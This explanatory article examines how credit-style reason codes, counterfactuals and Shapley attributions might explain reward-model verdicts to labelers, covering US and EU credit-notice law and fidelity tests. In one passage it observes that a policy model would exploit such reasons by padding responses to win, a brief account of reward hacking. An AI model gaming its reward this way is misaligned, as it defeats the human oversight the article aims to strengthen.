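# Reason-code explanations for people who check reward models

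## What are reason codes, and how could they explain a reward model's judgment?

Reason codes are short standard phrases that lenders and credit bureaus use to name the factors that counted against an applicant, such as "length of employment" or "excessive obligations in relation to income". American consumers see them on credit reports and in loan refusal letters, largely because federal law requires lenders to give reasons. A reward model, a much newer kind of scoring system, is an AI model that scores another AI model's response by predicting how well people would like it. Developers use these scores to train chatbots and other AI systems. Credit scores and reward scores both reduce many considerations to one number, which doesn't show how those considerations produced it. With a reward model, the person who wants to know is often a labeler, someone who compares or rates AI responses or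 checks the reward model's scores for them.

Labelers might be able to use something like reason codes, but no published experiment seems to have tried it. The evidence has to come from the use of reason codes in credit, from attempts to explain reward models in other ways, and from studies of people working with other kinds of AI advice.

### How a reward model learns to score

Training starts with comparisons, in which a labeler reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual rating scales, which are a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale that allows no tie. Developers commonly reduce either kind of rating to A or B before training. Lambert points out that the preferred response only has to be better than the other one, and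 both may be wrong.

From many such choices the model learns a score r for each response. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid turns the gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the model so that it assigns higher probabilities to the choices labelers made.

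A reward model's predictions depend only on the gap between two responses' scores, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. This is why Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, remark that the meaning of a reward score is unclear outside a comparison. An explanation of a score therefore needs a reference case to compare it with, and the rival response is the obvious candidate.

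The A-or-B label also doesn't record why the labeler preferred one response. Any trait that tends to separate preferred responses from rejected ones in the data can affect the score, whether or not anyone wanted it to. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste among the factors combined in that one number, along with the labeler's psychology and culture and the design of the interface.

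Some newer reward models write a critique as well as a score. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) separates "discriminative" models, which output only a score, from "generative" ones, which use a language model's ability to produce text. A critique looks like an explanation, but it may not describe how the model reached its score.

### Three jobs for a labeler

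What counts as a helpful explanation depends on what the labeler is doing, and "checking a reward model" covers rather different kinds of work.

A labeler may read two responses and pick one without seeing the reward model's verdict. The developer wants an independent human judgment, so any explanation that reveals the model's choice could undermine that independence.

The labeler may instead be checking an existing verdict. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes something close to this. Its annotators verified preference pairs with the help of AI-written guidelines. They could consult search engines and AI assistants, and had to use a search engine for factual claims, but they remained responsible for the final judgment. The reward model's mistakes on the verified pairs then guided which pairs AI systems labeled next.

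Raters who are supposed to choose their own answers can end up checking the AI's instead, even if nobody planned it. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested an assistant that split a question into subtasks, filled in the ones it was confident about, and left the rest to the human. On one set of factual questions, it filled in 96% of the subtasks and left none for the human in 86.5% of sessions. The raters mostly reviewed the AI's answers, and across the whole study they corrected fewer of its errors than unaided raters did.

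An auditor cares less about any single verdict than about patterns across thousands of them. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) had a GPT-4 model tag the texts in a public dataset of 160,800 response pairs for 19 features. Two were wanted (helpfulness and harmlessness) and 17 were "spoilers" such as eloquence and positive sentiment. They then regressed the reward model's scores, which ran from about −8.5 to 6.2, on the tags. With other tags equal, harmless text scored 2.09 points higher than harmful text, and eloquence added 0.81 points.

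In the same study, the reward model ranked the response the human had rejected first in 26% of pairs, but some of those human labels look doubtful. Where the reward model disagreed with the human choice both before and after training on the dataset, the GPT-4 tagger agreed with the human only 34% of the time. For someone checking a single verdict, a disagreement is a reason to look again, but it doesn't show whether the reward model or the human was wrong.

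### Three formats, in a credit denial

A lender might refuse an applicant because of their income and time in their current job. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) works through a similar case, in which the refusal can be explained in all three formats.

Top factors, which credit law calls principal reasons, are the few inputs that contributed most to the decision. For example, an applicant might read "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" and "length of employment". Credit scores come with these factors listed in order of influence, according to *What Are Credit Score Reason Codes?*, a guide on myFICO, the consumer website of the scoring company FICO. One example is code 14, "length of time accounts have been established". One missed payment can trigger several codes, and people with excellent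 scores also receive codes for the areas where they fell just short of full points.

A counterfactual is a changed version of the input that would have reversed the decision. For example, a rejected applicant would have got the loan with $5,000 more in income. A counterfactual gives the direction and size of the change, which a factor named on its own often does not.

An actionable reason names something the applicant can change. Suppose an applicant would have been approved with either $5,000 more in income or six more months in the job. If getting a raise would take six months of grueling work, the sensible advice is to stay in the job and wait. If the applicant needs money now and can move to a better-paid job, income seems like the right reason to give, but changing jobs resets the length of employment and may cause the next application to be rejected. Barocas and colleagues use this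 case to show that a model's features don't correspond neatly to the actions people take.

They also think the formats serve different purposes. Principal reasons are meant to justify the decision, since the applicant deserves to know what mattered most in it. Counterfactuals are meant to guide the applicant next time. A lender who reports only what is easiest to change could leave out that the decision depended on something the applicant can't change.

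### The same formats, on a reward model's verdict

Now take an invented reward model that scores three qualities from 0 to 1 and adds them up with fixed weights:

r = 0.5 × correctness + 0.3 × safety + 0.2 × length

It compares two responses to the same prompt.

| Quality | Weight | Response A | Response B | Contribution to A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.10 |
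| Safety | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Length | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | +0.14 |
| Total score | | 0.75 | 0.71 | +0.04 |

Some real systems work this way. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the same weighted sum for turning a rubric (a list of grading criteria) into a reward. The example is the easy case because its attribution, the division of the score among its factors, is exact. An ordinary reward model computes its score with a large neural network instead of such a formula, so somebody has to estimate the attribution.

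A list of top factors would put length first, which is useful to know because B would win by 0.10 without it. But if the interface shows only "length", the labeler won't learn that B was the more correct response, which is surely the most important fact. The labeler also can't tell from that word alone whether A gained by being long or by being short.

Reason codes also depend on the reference case, so two different lists can both be accurate. Length is the top factor when A is compared with B. When A is compared with a perfect score, roughly as FICO does for people with good credit, it loses 0.20 on correctness, 0.03 on safety and 0.02 on length, so its reason code becomes correctness.

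A counterfactual explanation would be that the verdict flips if A's length score falls below 0.7. A labeler can use this by imagining A with the padding cut and asking whether it would really be the worse answer. Jiang and colleagues built explanations of this kind for real reward models by having a language model rewrite the responses. They also kept the rewrites that did not flip the verdict, which they called semifactuals. In one of their examples, a response to a request for exam advice still won after a rewrite made it vague, but lost after a rewrite made it encourage cheating. In the invented case, cutting A's length score to 0.75 gives a semifactual, because A still wins by 0.72 to 0.71.

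However, someone has to choose which counterfactual to show. The verdict would also flip if A's correctness fell from 0.6 to just under 0.52, which is a smaller change in raw numbers than the drop in length. A program that searches for the smallest change that flips the verdict would therefore report correctness and might never mention length. Barocas and colleagues raise this problem for credit, where two lenders can rank the same features differently because they scale dollars against years differently. For a reward model, it means that a list of top factors and a counterfactual can direct a labeler to different features, even when both are computed correctly.

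The actionable reasons are the ones for B, the losing response. B would win with a length score above 0.4 or a correctness score above 0.88. Improving safety alone would not be enough, since even a perfect 1.0 there would leave B at 0.74. The labeler isn't going to rewrite B, but the policy model, the AI model being trained to earn high scores, would gain from acting on these reasons. Adding a few sentences is probably easier for it than getting more facts right, so the kind of reasons that offer helpful guidance in a credit letter would here describe the easiest way to win.

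None of the formats reports how close the two scores were. The sigmoid converts a score gap of 0.04 into a 51% probability that a person would prefer A, so the model predicts an almost even split between A and B. A labeler who sees only "A is better, because of length" could easily mistake this for a confident prediction.

How useful these formats are depends on the reader's job. Every format reveals the reward model's verdict to a labeler who is making a fresh choice, and Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found in *Human-AI Complementarity* that showing fact-checkers an AI's labels, confidence and explanations led to over-reliance. A checker gets the most from the full breakdown, including the negative contributions. An auditor learns little from a single "length" code but a good deal from a thousand of them.

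### Length by another name

Suppose the interface's designer thinks "length" sounds crude and relabels it "thoroughness" without changing any numbers. The labeler now reads that A won on thoroughness, which sounds like a good reason, and approves the verdict. The counterfactual becomes "A would have lost had it been less thorough", and the actionable reason for B becomes "be more thorough", although padding would be enough.

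People interpret a feature's name using what they already know. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019) reports a user study that hid the feature names so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Researchers who study reward models distinguish between closely related names for a similar reason. *BiasReducer* (2026) defines length bias as a preference for longer or shorter responses regardless of quality, and verbosity bias as a preference for needless detail or repetition. Credit regulators have faced this problem too. Under *Appendix C to Part 1002*, a set of sample denial notices from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a lender that looks only at bank references has to write "insufficient bank references" rather than tick the nearest available box, "insufficient credit references".

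Even an accurate "length" label doesn't establish whether the judgment was right, because people sometimes want a longer response. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that two methods of suppressing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favored the longer response. *One Bias After Another* (2026) requires only that length make no difference to the reward when correctness is held fixed, and that verbosity alone never lift a wrong answer over a right one. By that standard A's win is suspect, and a labeler who sees "length" at least has a reason to reread both responses.

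The two labels differ in fidelity and plausibility. Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did. Plausibility is how convincing people find it. "Length, +0.14" has complete fidelity but sounds like a poor reason to prefer an answer. "Thoroughness, +0.14" sounds better but describes the model less accurately. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) illustrates this distinction with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

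Plausibility is easy to measure by asking people, but fidelity is harder to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, notes that researchers have to rely on proxies, and that their conclusions can vary with the task and the model. One proxy is to change the responses and score them again. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) took a proposed reason for a reward model's preference, added the behavior it named to the losing response, removed it from the winning one, and checked whether the scores moved as the reason implied. Reasons written by GPT-4o, a capable general-purpose model, passed both tests only 35–38% of the time across three reward models. Some failures may come from clumsy rewriting, which can change more than intended. Still, it is evidently easier to produce fluent reasons than faithful ones.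 For the invented model, the equivalent test is to pad B with repeated sentences and score it again. If the score rises, the factor is length, even if the reason shown on the screen names something else.

### The applicant and the labeler

A credit notice goes to the applicant the model has judged, who knows the facts of the case firsthand, wants the loan, and has to take the lender's model as given. The applicant needs to know whether the lender got those facts right and what to do before applying again. A labeler, by contrast, evaluates the reward model itself. The labeler has no stake in whether response A or B wins and no reason to change either one, but needs to judge whether the model's reason was a good one. That judgment can then be used in training.

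Recourse is the ability of an affected party to get a different decision by changing something within its power. It has no obvious meaning for a labeler, who can simply overrule the verdict. A convincing but false explanation also harms a labeler's work differently than it harms a loan applicant. The applicant may work for months on the wrong thing, whereas a labeler who believes the explanation approves a bad verdict, and a later reward model may learn from that approval. In this respect the labeler is more like the judge in the reoffending case than the borrower.

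Barocas and colleagues observe that short explanations appeal to lenders partly because they protect trade secrets and make the model harder to game. A developer also has less reason to hide a reward model from the people it pays to check it, though many of them work for outside vendors. Limited attention is still a reason to keep explanations short, but with three qualities and fixed weights, the developer could show the whole table on the screen.

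## What does consumer credit law require an explanation to say?

When an American lender refuses an applicant, it owes the applicant a short, accurate list of the main factors that counted against them. It doesn't have to explain how those factors affected the decision or what would have led to approval. Congress created this duty in 1976 by amending the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the federal law against discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) maintains the detailed rules, Regulation B, and publishes official comments on how to apply them.

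### Reasons for a decision and reasons for a score

Section 1002.9 of Regulation B requires a lender to tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of getting all the information it normally considers. The duty covers refusals and other "adverse actions", which include closing an account, making its terms worse, or declining to raise a credit limit, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The lender can either give its reasons or tell the applicant how to get them.

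The reasons have to be specific. A lender can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score, because the applicant would learn only that they were turned down. Similarly, a labeler who reads "response A scored higher" learns the result but not the reason for it.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) separately requires a company that relies on a credit score when it turns someone down to disclose the score and the "key factors" that lowered it, in order of their effect. The list generally has at most four factors, or five if one of them is the number of inquiries (requests to see the person's credit report). The CFPB (2024) later explained in a circular that FCRA's notice rules apply to anyone who acts on a consumer report, including employers, landlords and insurers, while ECOA's apply only to creditors.

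A lender can't use the FCRA list to satisfy ECOA. An applicant with a good credit score might be refused because the loan is too large for their income, and the factors that lowered the score wouldn't explain that refusal. Likewise, a labeler checking why response A beat response B needs the reasons A won, which a list of A's weakest qualities wouldn't supply.

### What counts as a reason

Most of the detail is in the CFPB's official comments, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender "actually considered or scored". If the decision came from a scoring system, the lender may list only factors in that system and must include every factor that was a principal reason. This applies even when an applicant may not see how the factor relates to repaying a loan, as with the comments' example, "age of automobile".

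The law puts fidelity ahead of plausibility, in the terms used for reward models. A lender may not replace an odd factor with a more respectable one, as the interface designer did when they relabeled "length" as "thoroughness".

The comments require very little else about each factor. A lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor hurt the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Lenders also don't have to give a set number of reasons, though the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. Barocas and colleagues note that lenders give no more than four in practice, even though only FCRA sets that limit.

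The preference for short lists can conflict with the ban on leaving out a principal reason. Suppose six factors each lowered an applicant's score by about the same number of points. The lender can list all six, which the CFPB considers unhelpful, or decide that two of them weren't "principal", a term that neither the statute nor the regulation defines clearly. Lenders would probably face this choice more often with a complex model whose score is spread over hundreds of inputs. The problem would arise regularly with a reward model, which has no short list of inputs.

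When a credit decision has several stages, the reasons must come from the stage that produced the refusal. If an applicant passes the scoring system but a loan officer turns them down, the lender must give the factors the officer reviewed. If both stages contributed, the reasons must come from both. When a single fact such as a bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that fact. A developer that screened responses with a safety filter before scoring them would need to record which stage rejected each response. Otherwise, a labeler could receive the reward model's reasons for a rejection made by the filter.

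### Two ways to choose the reasons

The comments give two example methods for choosing reasons from a scoring system. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, either for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark or for all applicants. A lender may use any other method that gives results substantially similar to either.

The choice can change the answer. Here is an invented scoring system with a pass mark of 100.

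| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of applicants who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 27 | 40 |
| Length of employment | 8 | 20 | 18 |
| Income | 30 | 28 | 30 |
| Age of accounts | 34 | 27 | 30 |
| Total | 92 | 102 | 118 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant is 12 points behind on length of employment and 7 points behind on payment history. Compared with all applicants, the applicant is 10 points behind on length of employment and 20 points behind on payment history. A lender that named only the largest shortfall would give a different reason under each method, and the comments allow both methods.

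The applicant needs eight more points to pass, and neither comparison shows how to get them. Raising their payment history to the average of those who just passed would add only seven, so they would score 99 and be refused again. Income isn't a shortfall under either method, but if another $5,000 a year were worth eight points, a raise of that size would get them the loan.

Barocas and colleagues trace this to the reference case. Both methods compare the applicant with an average, although the pass mark separates approval from refusal. They therefore pick out the applicant's most serious weaknesses and can miss a small deficit that would be easy to fix. Barocas and colleagues add that it's unclear whether lenders use either method. How well the more common techniques for computing top factors work is a separate problem.

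The law also doesn't specify how to test whether a reason is accurate. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue that the regulation's text and the law's purposes require reasons that reflect the real basis of the model's decision. But they prove that common tests for this can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test keeps only the named factors and checks whether the model gives the same answer, while another removes them and checks whether the answer weakens.

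An applicant might have a bankruptcy and heavy debts, either of which would be enough for a refusal. The reason "bankruptcy" does well on a test that gives the model only that fact, because the model still refuses. It does badly on a test that removes the bankruptcy, because the model still refuses over the debts. The applicant should surely hear about both, but someone has to choose a test before calling a notice inaccurate for listing only one. Shanklin and colleagues think the setting can justify some of these choices and will leave others open. Developers would have to make the same choices for a reward model, without a statute to narrow them.

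### Why Congress wanted lenders to give reasons

Courts and Congress have given three main purposes for the notices, which the CFPB collected in its 2022 circular.

The notice requirement is supposed to deter discrimination, because a lender that knows it will have to explain a refusal has a reason not to base it on race or sex. The Senate committee report on the 1976 amendments called the requirement "a strong and necessary adjunct" to the law's purpose of preventing discrimination, and federal appeals courts repeated the argument in 1983 and 2004.

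Notices also expose errors. If a lender acted on wrong or incomplete information, the applicant is often the person best placed to notice.

Finally, notices educate applicants about what counted against them, so they can try to improve their credit. According to the Senate report, the notices would also increase competition among lenders, though this benefit gets less attention.

A reason can serve one of these purposes without serving the others. "Length of employment" prompts an applicant to check whether the lender has the right starting date for their job, so it may well expose an error. It does much less to educate them, because it doesn't tell them how many more months they would need. It deters discrimination only if the lender expects someone to question whether length of employment was the real reason.

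### No duty to give a counterfactual or recourse

The law's educational purpose is the best argument for reading it as requiring counterfactuals. Barocas and colleagues quote legislative history in which Congress expected rejected applicants to learn where and how their credit was deficient, for example because they had lived in the area only a short time, had recently changed jobs, or already had too much debt. They grant that counterfactuals seem to serve this aim, and they cite scholars who have proposed using them for the notices.

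However, the rules require less than Congress described. The legislative history uses the phrase "short residence", but the official comments accept "length of residence", which doesn't say whether the residence was too short or too long. A lender that doesn't have to give the direction of a change clearly doesn't have to give its size, and a counterfactual needs both.

A counterfactual on its own might even break the rules. In the invented credit case, "you would have been approved with $5,000 more in income" is true, but it mentions neither length of employment nor payment history, the two factors on which the applicant was behind. A lender that sent only this sentence would probably be leaving out a principal reason, which the comments forbid. The lender could add the sentence to a proper list of reasons, and many applicants would presumably be glad to have it.

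The law doesn't require recourse either. The CFPB lists being a minor among the facts that can trigger an automatic refusal. The lender must disclose that reason, even though the applicant can't do anything to change it. This fits Barocas and colleagues' view of principal reasons as a justification, since a fact the applicant can't change can be the whole reason for a refusal. Current notice law doesn't settle whether lenders should also owe people recourse, which is a question of policy and ethics.

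### Complex models and the withdrawn guidance

Regulators wrote these rules with simpler scoring systems in mind (the official comments date from 1985), and lenders have since adopted machine learning models that are hard to interpret. In 2022 the CFPB said that a lender still had to give specific reasons even if its model was too complex for it to identify them. Not understanding the model was no defense, and a lender that couldn't give accurate reasons couldn't use the model for credit decisions.

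In a footnote to the circular, the CFPB did not forbid methods that explain a model after the fact by approximating it, but it said lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. Most of the GPT-4o explanations of reward models that He, Wu and colleagues checked would probably not meet that standard, because they failed at least one test.

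The second circular, released in September 2023, was about vague reasons. The CFPB said that if an algorithm refused an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would likely be an unlawful description, even if the lender believed that profession mattered because it predicts income. Similarly, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped would likely need to give details, such as the type of store, not just "purchasing history". The CFPB reasoned that specificity matters most when the factor is surprising, because the applicant has no way to guess it.

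This standard is also useful for a labeler's screen. A reward model might favor responses that open with a compliment, and a developer might believe this is because users find compliments friendly. Giving "friendliness" as the reason, instead of the opening compliment, would be like giving "projected income" when the actual factor was profession.

On May 12, 2025, the CFPB (2025) withdrew much of the guidance it had issued since 2011, including both circulars, which are listed on its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, counts 67 withdrawn documents. According to NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the bureau said it withdrew them because of a general policy against issuing guidance and didn't dispute the content of any of them.

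The withdrawal did not change the underlying duty, because the circulars only interpreted the statute and Regulation B. The rules on accuracy and completeness are in the official comments, which remain in force. NCLC (2026) still described the specific-reasons requirement as current law in August 2026. The withdrawal did remove the CFPB's worked examples about professions and shopping and its explicit answer about complex models, so lenders may have a little more room to argue about how specific a reason has to be.

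### What changed in 2026 and 2027

The CFPB then changed Regulation B itself, in a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026, according to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley. The rule removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking practice that disadvantaged a protected group, even unintentionally. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programs for disadvantaged groups, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page. Neither source mentions any change to the notice duty.

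An accurate reason may still reveal that a lender relies on something that mostly excludes one group, but under Regulation B the applicant can no longer build a case on that effect alone. The notice therefore probably deters intentional discrimination more than it deters careless use of data.

In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported a warning from Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. A notice that lists "length of employment" could be accurate without revealing this problem to the applicant. Reason codes name the input a model used, but the reader needs another source to learn what that input stands for.

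From January 1, 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). Banks will also have to show a customer all the data that AI used to deny a loan or a new account, and provide a way to correct mistakes. This should expose more factual errors than a list of four reasons, because customers will be able to see a wrong entry even if it wasn't a principal reason. But a full list of data doesn't tell customers which entries mattered, so they will still need the federal notice.

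### The European approach

In Europe, explanations of automated decisions fall under data protection law. Lawyers argued for years over whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to them. Barocas and colleagues report that the EU's official working party on data protection concluded that the GDPR requires at least explanations of specific decisions. Some researchers proposed counterfactuals as a way to comply.

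In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22, in which a mobile phone company had turned down a customer in Austria after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that giving them a complex formula would not be enough. It also suggested that telling someone how far different data would have changed the result might be sufficient. A counterfactual explanation may therefore comply with EU law, whereas American law requires the principal reasons.

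Two newer EU laws address credit more directly. Article 86 of the AI Act lets people affected by certain high-risk AI decisions, including some based on credit scoring, ask for an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right was originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, so that date may no longer apply. The new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from November 20, 2026, gives consumers a right to human intervention when a lender assesses them automatically, including an explanation of the assessment and a chance to ask for a review of the decision.

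### Which purposes a labeler shares

Labelers clearly share only one of the three American purposes, exposing errors, and they look for a different kind of error than credit applicants do. An applicant checks for wrong facts, such as late payments they never made. Applicants have no say in how much late payments should count, and the law protects the lender's freedom to use factors that make little sense to them. A labeler is looking for a factor that shouldn't have counted, or that counted too much. To find one, they need to know whether each factor raised or lowered the score and by how much, which lenders may leave out of a credit notice.

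Education is a mixed benefit for labelers. Someone who learns that a reward model gives long answers higher scores can watch for padding in the next batch, and auditors want to learn this kind of thing. But a labeler making new comparisons might begin to predict which answer the model would score higher and choose it more often, even when the screen doesn't show the model's verdict.

Labelers aren't at risk of the model discriminating against them, so deterrence has no direct equivalent for them, but it could work on developers. A company that expects its labelers to see "length" on thousands of verdicts has a reason to fix the model before they complain. It could also leave the model as it is and change the label to "thoroughness". A lender that relabeled its reasons in a similar way would risk breaking the law, but ECOA's notice rules apply only to creditors.

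## Do lists of top factors name what drove a credit score?

A lender that wants to report its principal reasons honestly still has to work out what they were. With a traditional scorecard, this takes only subtraction, because each factor adds its own points regardless of the others. In a machine learning model, factors can interact. A missed payment might matter a lot for someone with a short credit history and hardly at all for someone with a long one, so it has no fixed number of points.

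Researchers usually divide a score among a model's inputs using a rule from game theory, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the gains of a joint venture among its partners. The better versions of this method do identify factors that credit models relied on. But the order of the list can depend heavily on whom the lender compares the applicant with, and a short list can leave out the factor most worth correcting.

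### Switching factors one at a time

The method starts with a reference case, such as an approved applicant, and replaces its values with the refused applicant's, one factor at a time. It attributes each change in the score to the factor just replaced. After the last replacement, the record matches the refused applicant's, so the changes add up to the whole gap between the two scores.

When factors interact, how much changing one factor moves the score depends on which others have already changed. In an invented risk score where higher is worse, the reference applicant scores 10. A missed payment alone would raise the score to 12, a short credit history alone would raise it to 11, and both together would raise it to 17.

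| Order of switching | Missed payment adds | Short history adds |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment first | 2 | 5 |
| Short history first | 6 | 1 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 4 | 3 |

The averages add up to the gap of 7. With more factors, the calculation uses every possible order. Ten factors have over 3.6 million orders, but these all use the same 1,024 mixed records, in which each factor has either the reference's value or the applicant's. The computer only has to score those records, although each extra factor doubles their number.

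Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets several fairness conditions, including that a partner who contributes nothing gets nothing. That is a good argument for dividing money this way, but it doesn't show that the factor with the biggest share is the best reason to give a refused applicant.

### The Wells Fargo method

Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo adapted the Shapley rule for refusal notices in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). The bank later applied for a patent on the method. It uses a variant called baseline Shapley, which has a single reference record, whereas the better-known SHAP software averages over many. The method divides the log-odds of default, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability that the applicant won't repay.

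They tested the method with a neural network on simulated data for 50,000 credit card customers, using ten inputs. They refused anyone with a default probability above 25%. Their reference applicant had the 75th-percentile value on every input and a default probability of 1.6%.

One refused applicant had a predicted probability of 85.8%. The inputs that contributed most, taken separately, were the number of accounts at least 30 days late (31% of the gap), the amount overdue (29%), credit age (27%) and a second count of late accounts (17%). The shares add up to more than 100% because other inputs counted slightly in the applicant's favor. In a notice listing four reasons, three would have been about late payments.

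Nair and colleagues therefore grouped related inputs and switched each group as a unit. Late payments then accounted for 76% of the gap and credit age for 30%, which is easier to read and closer to a normal reason code. Grouping also avoids some of the impossible records that switching inputs separately can create, such as an applicant with a large overdue amount but no overdue accounts. The model's score for such an applicant is unreliable.

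The other refused applicant was a much closer case, with a predicted probability of 29.4%. In log-odds, this applicant was only 0.22 above the cutoff but 3.24 above the reference, so about 93% of the gap that the method divided was on the approved side of the cutoff. The resulting list (credit age, then inquiries) explains why this applicant looked riskier than a very safe one, but it may not be the best explanation of why they narrowly missed approval.

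### Factors that matter only together

Shanklin and colleagues use the Wells Fargo method to show how a notice can leave out the most useful reasons. In their example, a short credit history and high utilization (the share of available credit in use) raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but only when both are present. Delinquency (late payments) adds 3 by itself, and inquiries add 2.5.

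Of the first two factors, the one that switches earlier adds nothing, and the other then adds 4. Each switches earlier in half of the orders, so each gets an average of 2.

| Factor | Shapley value | Drop in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |

A notice with room for two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. But correcting either omitted factor would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed one. If the credit bureau had recorded the applicant's utilization wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

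Ranking factors by the right-hand column instead can also fail, as an example from Shanklin and colleagues shows. Suppose the model applies a penalty if either of two factors is adverse, and the applicant has both. Correcting just one leaves the penalty in place, so a ranking by individual corrections would give both factors zero, even though together they caused the whole penalty.

If that penalty is also 4, the Shapley values are again 2 and 2. The factor that switches first adds all 4 and the other adds nothing, so the average is the same. An applicant who saw "2 and 2" couldn't tell whether fixing one of the problems would remove the whole penalty or none of it.

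Naming the combination of factors could still mislead a borrower. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a summary of research by a nonprofit that studies financial technology, considers a model in which late mortgage payments signal much more risk when the mortgage is large. A borrower told that both late payments and mortgage size mattered might hurry to pay down the mortgage and fall behind on other loans. FinRegLab adds that the existing tools for complex models couldn't directly identify such interactions.

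A labeler wouldn't have the borrower's problem, because they don't act on the reasons the way a borrower does, and they would benefit from seeing the combination of factors. Suppose a reward model favored numbered lists only in long answers. The explanation would divide that effect between length and formatting, and with enough other factors, neither might rank near the top. The labeler would then miss the kind of quirk they were supposed to catch.

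### Why fidelity tests disagree

Shanklin and colleagues prove that fidelity tests can rank explanations in opposite orders. They use a small model with four factors, which gives a score of 20 when all four are present. Three competing explanations each rank the factors differently, so each has a different top two.

| Top two factors | Error in predicting the effect of removing each factor (lower is better) | Score lost when only the top two remain (lower is better) | Score lost when the top two are removed (higher is better) |
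|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does best on one test. Removing factor 1 lowers the score by 12 points, far more than removing any other single factor, yet the explanations that do best on the last two tests both omit it from their top two. They omit it because factors 1 and 2 raise the score very little without the others. Erratic model behavior isn't the reason, since adding a factor never lowers the score.

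These tests can all be right, because they measure different things. As the bankruptcy example showed, a factor can be enough for a refusal without the refusal depending on it. Requiring a notice to be accurate doesn't settle whether a listed factor must be enough for the refusal or the refusal must depend on it. Shanklin and colleagues call fidelity "incompletely specified" for this reason. They rewrote eight published tests in a common form and found that the tests differ in which altered inputs they use, what result counts in an explanation's favor, and how they combine the results.

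A labeler who sees "length" as the reason response A won mainly wants to know whether A would still win without the extra length. That matters more than whether length alone would have been enough, so a removal test seems like the right choice.

### Tests on real credit records

Most of the evidence on how these tools perform with real applicants comes from one study, first published in 2022 and updated in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023). Blattner and Spiess worked with FinRegLab at Stanford and knew of no other independent public evaluation of its kind. They used American credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017 to build four models that predicted serious trouble with credit card debt. The two fairly simple models used 44 inputs, and the two complex ones used 652.

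They then took 3,000 applicants whom one of the complex models gave more than a 10% chance of default and treated them as rejected. They used tools from five companies, along with several open-source ones, to identify the four inputs that most drove each rejection. Some of the tools used SHAP, and others used LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behavior around one applicant.

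Nobody knew the true drivers, so Blattner and Spiess devised two indirect tests. In the first, they looked for other applicants with nearly the same values on the four named inputs. If the model approved many of them, something other than those inputs must have mattered. In the second, they changed the four inputs, in the applicant's favor where possible, and checked whether the model would now approve the applicant. They also ran both tests on four inputs picked at random.

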